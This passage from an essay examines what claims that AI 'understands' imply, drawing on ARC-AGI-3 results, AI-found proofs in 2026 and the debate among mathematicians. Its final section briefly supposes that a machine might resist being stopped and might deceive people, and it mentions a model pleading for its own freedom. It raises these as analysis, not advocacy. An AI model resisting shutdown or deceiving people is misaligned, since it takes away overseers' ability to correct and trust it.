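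The rise from under 1 to 100 per cent in eight months shows that a machine can now work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar small games at least as efficiently as people do, but not how it gained this ability. Developers could have trained their models on large numbers of invented games, as the foundation believes they did with puzzles for the earlier versions. If so, the games were less new to Astra than to the people, and the foundation could still be right that models depend on what their training covered. If not, that view would be hard to defend. The scores alone can't show whether this happened, but testing models on very different games that no developer had prepared for would help.

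A high score doesn't require a model like Astra. Faisal reports that the winner of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent with a program that runs offline. Its designers built it for this competition, so we can infer very little from the score about what it could do on other tasks.

### Five steps applied to one claim

A reader of these results might say, "Astra understands games it has never seen." Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for assessing such claims.

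The first step is to specify the system, because "Astra" could mean the model alone or the model with software that supports it while it plays. Chen and colleagues call the combination an embedded system, and both of ARC Prize's scores are for embedded systems. The claim is most plausible for Astra with the adapter.

The second step is to specify what the system is supposed to understand. In this test, it is how unfamiliar games of a limited kind work. The games are turn-based, fit on a small grid and use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. None depends on bluffing a human opponent, as poker does.

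The next step is to specify what counts as understanding. On an ability-based account, which is closest to the functional criterion, the relevant abilities include playing a new game well and answering what-if questions about it. On a model-based account, Astra also needs an internal model of the game that guides its moves. One can also add requirements about history or experience. Anyone who thinks understanding must involve experience should say so at this step, because no test score will help settle the question.

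The fourth step compares the claim with the evidence and narrows it where necessary. The scores support the claim that Astra can play the games. Its shorthand suggests that it has a model of each game, but the test with Othello-GPT was stronger because researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board and saw its moves change to match. Researchers could run a similar test on Astra by altering one rule in its notes and checking whether it plays by the altered rule. They could also change a rule of the game halfway through a level and count how many moves Astra needs to adjust.

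The fifth step is to state the claim that the earlier steps still support. When GPT-6 Astra has access to its earlier reasoning, it can figure out how small, unfamiliar grid games work well enough to finish most levels in fewer moves than a typical person. This is considerable understanding of those games on an ability-based account, and probably understanding on a model-based account too, pending an experiment on the notes.

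## What claims about understanding say about AI capabilities

People who ask whether an AI system understands often want to know what it will be able to do. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 shows why two inferences people make about this are mistaken. Masley observes that those who say AI can't really think usually infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so isn't especially dangerous. Others read that a model has proved a famous theorem and expect it to be as dependable as a human expert in everything else.

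### From "it only predicts" to "it can't"

The inference to a limit on ability has three steps.

1. The system only predicts words, or it feels nothing.
2. Discovering something new takes more than predicting words, or takes feeling.
3. So the system will never discover anything new.

People usually leave out the middle step, a factual claim about discovery that needs its own evidence. A few abilities do require feeling by definition. A being that feels nothing can't share a widow's grief, however well it describes grief. But nobody has shown that finding a proof requires feeling, and a satnav plans journeys though nobody thinks it feels anything.

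The same conclusion used to have better support from the mistakes machines made at the time, because observed failures are better evidence about ability than a description of how a system learned. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at adding many numbers or multiplying large ones. He thought AI was a long way from taking one of his research papers, filling in the details of the proofs and checking them. Even this evidence soon went out of date. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he "failed to imagine" that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

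### What a system was trained to do and what it is

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system that outputs tokens may still be thinking, just as a picture stored as ones and zeros can still show a red flower. Scott Alexander explains the confusion more fully in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) by distinguishing the process that shaped a system from what the system does once shaped. Evolution shaped people by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum carries the one without thinking about either.

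Alexander compares people and language models at four levels.

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for reproduction | Companies design for profit |
| Main way of learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world | A model of the world |
| Machinery underneath | Strange patterns in neurons | Strange patterns in artificial neurons |

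The entry about sensations comes from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Alexander suggests that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once she can add, she is doing arithmetic and has no sense of predicting anything.

For a language model, he uses research at Anthropic on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. This is a prediction task because a line break is a token. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that with how many will fit. Claude represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares two counts by a kind of rotation. Using a separate internal direction for every possible count would take 100 directions for a line of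 100 characters, and models can't handle values precisely enough to use a single direction along which the count rises. Nothing in Claude's method resembles a record of how often a line break follows a particular word.

The argument doesn't need predictive coding, a contested theory of the brain. The comparison with evolution, which Keller and Eisenmann also use, is enough. But that comparison can't show which abilities a particular model has, and training does affect those abilities, as it did in the Manhattan network that had seen only shortest routes. Alexander accepts that people and models will have different strengths because they have had to predict different things. He also mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy using a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. A system's training goal is therefore an unreliable guide both to what it can do and to what it will do in conditions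 unlike those it was trained in.

Even an accurate account of a language model leaves out the rest of the product people use. *Six misconceptions about large language models* explains that software around a model can treat its output as a command, run a search or a calculation, and put the result into the next prompt. Each step is still next-token prediction, but the whole loop can make decisions and act on them. The paper reports that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science overlooked this in their policies, which in April 2026 told authors that language models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking". It recommends asking which creative or critical tasks are at issue and how reliably a given system does them.

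### Two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. An internal OpenAI system found the proof in 88 hours using about 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

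The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute affects the assessment of the system's ability as well as who gets credit, because carrying out somebody else's idea shows less ability than finding it. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence from the other proof.

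That proof concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both use every product that can be formed by multiplying one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut gives its determinant in only a few thousand steps, but the best known method for the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, or about a million when n is 20.

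In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut like the determinant's. More exactly, no method built from additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Mathematicians write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI proof that the number of steps must be at least

exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

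for some positive constant c, once n is large enough. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n however large k is, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

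Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models can't have memorised a proof. Anyone who concluded from "it only predicts" that such systems would never settle a famous open problem was therefore wrong, but the proofs don't show which of their premises was false.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics respond to each achievement by saying that nobody denied AI could do that, and then name something else it can't do. This is a fair criticism of people who never say what would change their minds. It doesn't apply to a sceptic who names a different ability because the last result gave no evidence about that ability.

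### Why one success predicts less than it would in a person

A mathematician who proved VP ≠ VNP could almost certainly write a readable paper about it, cite the right earlier work and find the mistake in a student's attempt. These abilities usually occur together in people, so we can trust an expert to do many things we have never seen her do. We can't assume that they occur together in a machine. In the research on potemkin understanding, for example, models could define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

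In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the author's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, and that its citations were often irrelevant. The paper contained a proof even though a person who wrote like that would probably not have one.

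But the bad writing doesn't show that AI can't explain the proof. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for two properties of a component of the proof, it put them together from claims scattered across the paper. Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of the whole paper and got one. William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, reports this in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) and wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. The system's mathematics was better than its prose, so neither was a good guide to the other.

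Success is uneven within mathematics too. The AI solved 372 of the problems OpenAI gave it, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that this was under 10 per cent, so there must have been more than 3,700 problems. No human mathematician has a comparable record, but a reader who saw only the solutions would badly overestimate the AI's chance of solving the next problem.

P versus NP, for example, remains unsolved. The question is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying every group. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP may be a smaller step towards an answer than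 they appear, because they concern calculations limited to adding and multiplying, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) may be much weaker than ordinary computing. He considers P versus NP still far out of reach "for man or machine". Given his record, which he openly acknowledges, his view is a reason for caution about the next result rather than a firm limit.

Outside mathematics, the contrast can be greater. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, supplied the main ideas for a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that the same model had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and mostly used an Anthropic model instead. This is one writer's opinion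 of a new product, but the mathematical results give no reason to reject it.

### Whose understanding the medallists meant

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding and insight. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will damage the process by which mathematicians discuss a new proof, simplify it, and finally put it in a textbook.

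The statement is about students, talks and what it calls the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. In June, Leiden University (2026) had quoted Peter Scholze, one of the 25, as saying that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". Someone can agree with both the statement and Scholze and still believe that the AI understands its proofs perfectly.

Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as a convenient proxy for competence, whereas the medallists treat a solved problem as a proxy for some person having understood something new. The medallists' proxy was reliable as long as only people solved problems, but AI has made it unreliable. The headline of Brumfiel (2026), *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, makes the same point about the Navier–Stokes proof. A more extreme case is the generalised Riemann hypothesis,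 a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, whose AI proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson predicts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

Universities have the same difficulty with job candidates, since a paper no longer shows that its human author understands it. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists. Hiring committees would consider at most three works by each candidate from July 2026 onwards. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for instance by having her explain them at a blackboard, which applies Turing's oral examination to a person.

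The same kind of examination could show whether a machine understands its proof. For a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a natural question is what happens in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and the theorem is false. Some step in the proof must therefore fail, and a system that understands the proof should be able to find that step and explain why it fails. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without testing whether its author can answer such a question.

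Leading mathematicians disagree about whether understanding is the main goal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who want understanding because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

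Gowers agrees that people learn from attempting problems. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which always increase by 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but because of these experiments he later understood the relevant algebra much better. If an AI system had given him the answer, he would have had no reason to do them.

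Gowers's research group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. He writes that language models can now prove theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main reasons for its work. His experience suggests that the models may reach the same results as people by different methods, and so may also make different kinds of mistakes.

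Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a sharper reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. On this view, building on a machine's proof just continues an existing practice. But people wrote the classification proof, and somebody understood each part at the time, whereas with a new AI proof there may be nobody to ask except the AI.

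In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but says that universities have long rewarded the number of papers instead. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and still have some fundamental limitation. The faster network method somewhat supports both his doubt and the hope that people can learn from AI. Its three human authors checked the AI's ideas, then simplified and clarified them, so the transmission chain seems to have worked in that case.

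### Whether AI has reached human-level intelligence

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI is already clear. They point out that we call people intelligent without expecting them to be perfect or good at everything. They think current language models meet the standard we apply to people, which is broad competence with reasonable depth.

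Melanie Mitchell is more doubtful. She argues in an interview with Quanta Magazine that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it works by mechanisms unlike ours. She would adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. An intelligence could match people across a wide range of tasks and still fail where no person would. The *Nature* article makes a claim about the range of tasks, while Mitchell mainly worries about what we can infer from a good score. The article's claim about intelligence doesn't depend on inferring "as reliable as a human" from "human-level", which would be a mistake.

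*Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the models simulators of discourse and task performance, rather than "parrots" or "minds". The paper separates competence at tasks from agency, which involves having one's own beliefs and aims. A model can write an excellent plea for its own freedom because it is competent at writing pleas, so the text alone doesn't show that it wants to be free.

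In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in people and organisations will do more to determine AI's effects.

Training helps explain such a gap, because developers can reward correct answers automatically when a computer can check them. Advice on whether to close a village school is harder to reward this way, because people disagree about what good advice would be and may not find out for years whether it was good. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, so a system's success in it is a poor guide to how well the system would advise on the school.

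Checking has had a visible effect in mathematics. According to Aaronson, by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had not held up. As Gasarch notes, people still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians meant.

The gap may not last. Developers could find ways to check more kinds of work, or skills from checkable tasks could carry over to others. People who treat the gap as permanent don't show what open-ended tasks require that the systems can't acquire. The broader argument that AI systems are limited because they "only predict" has the same problem.

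### Risk, trust and moral standing

A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. To estimate such a risk, we need to know what the program can do, what access it has and what it tends to do with that access. A system can work persistently towards a result without wanting it in the way a person would. A chess engine, for example, defends its king very effectively, though nobody thinks it minds losing. A lack of feelings or desires is therefore not enough to conclude, as some people do, that a machine wouldn't resist being stopped.

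Mathematical ability can itself create risks. In December 2026, Mowshowitz reported that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after advances in codebreaking. People who rely on the old encryption have the same reason to replace it whether the systems that break it understand number theory or only simulate someone who does.

In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risks of AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves that AI is developing fast enough to be very worrying. They are well placed to judge how fast AI has improved at mathematics. They are less able to judge from that experience whether it can deceive people or run a power station, and those abilities need separate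 evidence.

How much to trust a system depends more on the pattern of its failures than on whether the word "understands" applies to it. Suppose two systems each diagnose 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare disease, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. One makes its 50 mistakes at random, while the other misses every case of the rare disease and gets everyone else right. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the first would still be right about 95 per cent of the time, but the second only 50 per cent. The AI weather model trained without data on the strongest storms had a similar weakness.

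A doctor choosing between these systems should ask how well each performs when the mix of patients changes, and whether it warns her when a case is unlike those it has handled. Evidence about understanding is useful if it helps answer such questions. She can also rely on a system she doesn't trust much if she can easily check each answer, as mathematicians do when they check proofs with Lean.

Whether a machine has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, is a separate question from whether it understands. Kicking a mouse is wrong because it hurts the mouse, even though the mouse can't do algebra. A system could prove theorems that no person can follow and still have no interests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing. A failed reasoning test is likewise not evidence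 that a system can't suffer.

If understanding is defined to include experience, a machine that understands is conscious. But nobody can establish that it understands without first establishing that it has experiences, so the claim that it understands adds no evidence about consciousness. Some philosophers think that a being with its own aims might matter morally even if it felt nothing. On their view, abilities such as forming and revising one's own goals would bear on moral standing, but a proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't test those abilities.
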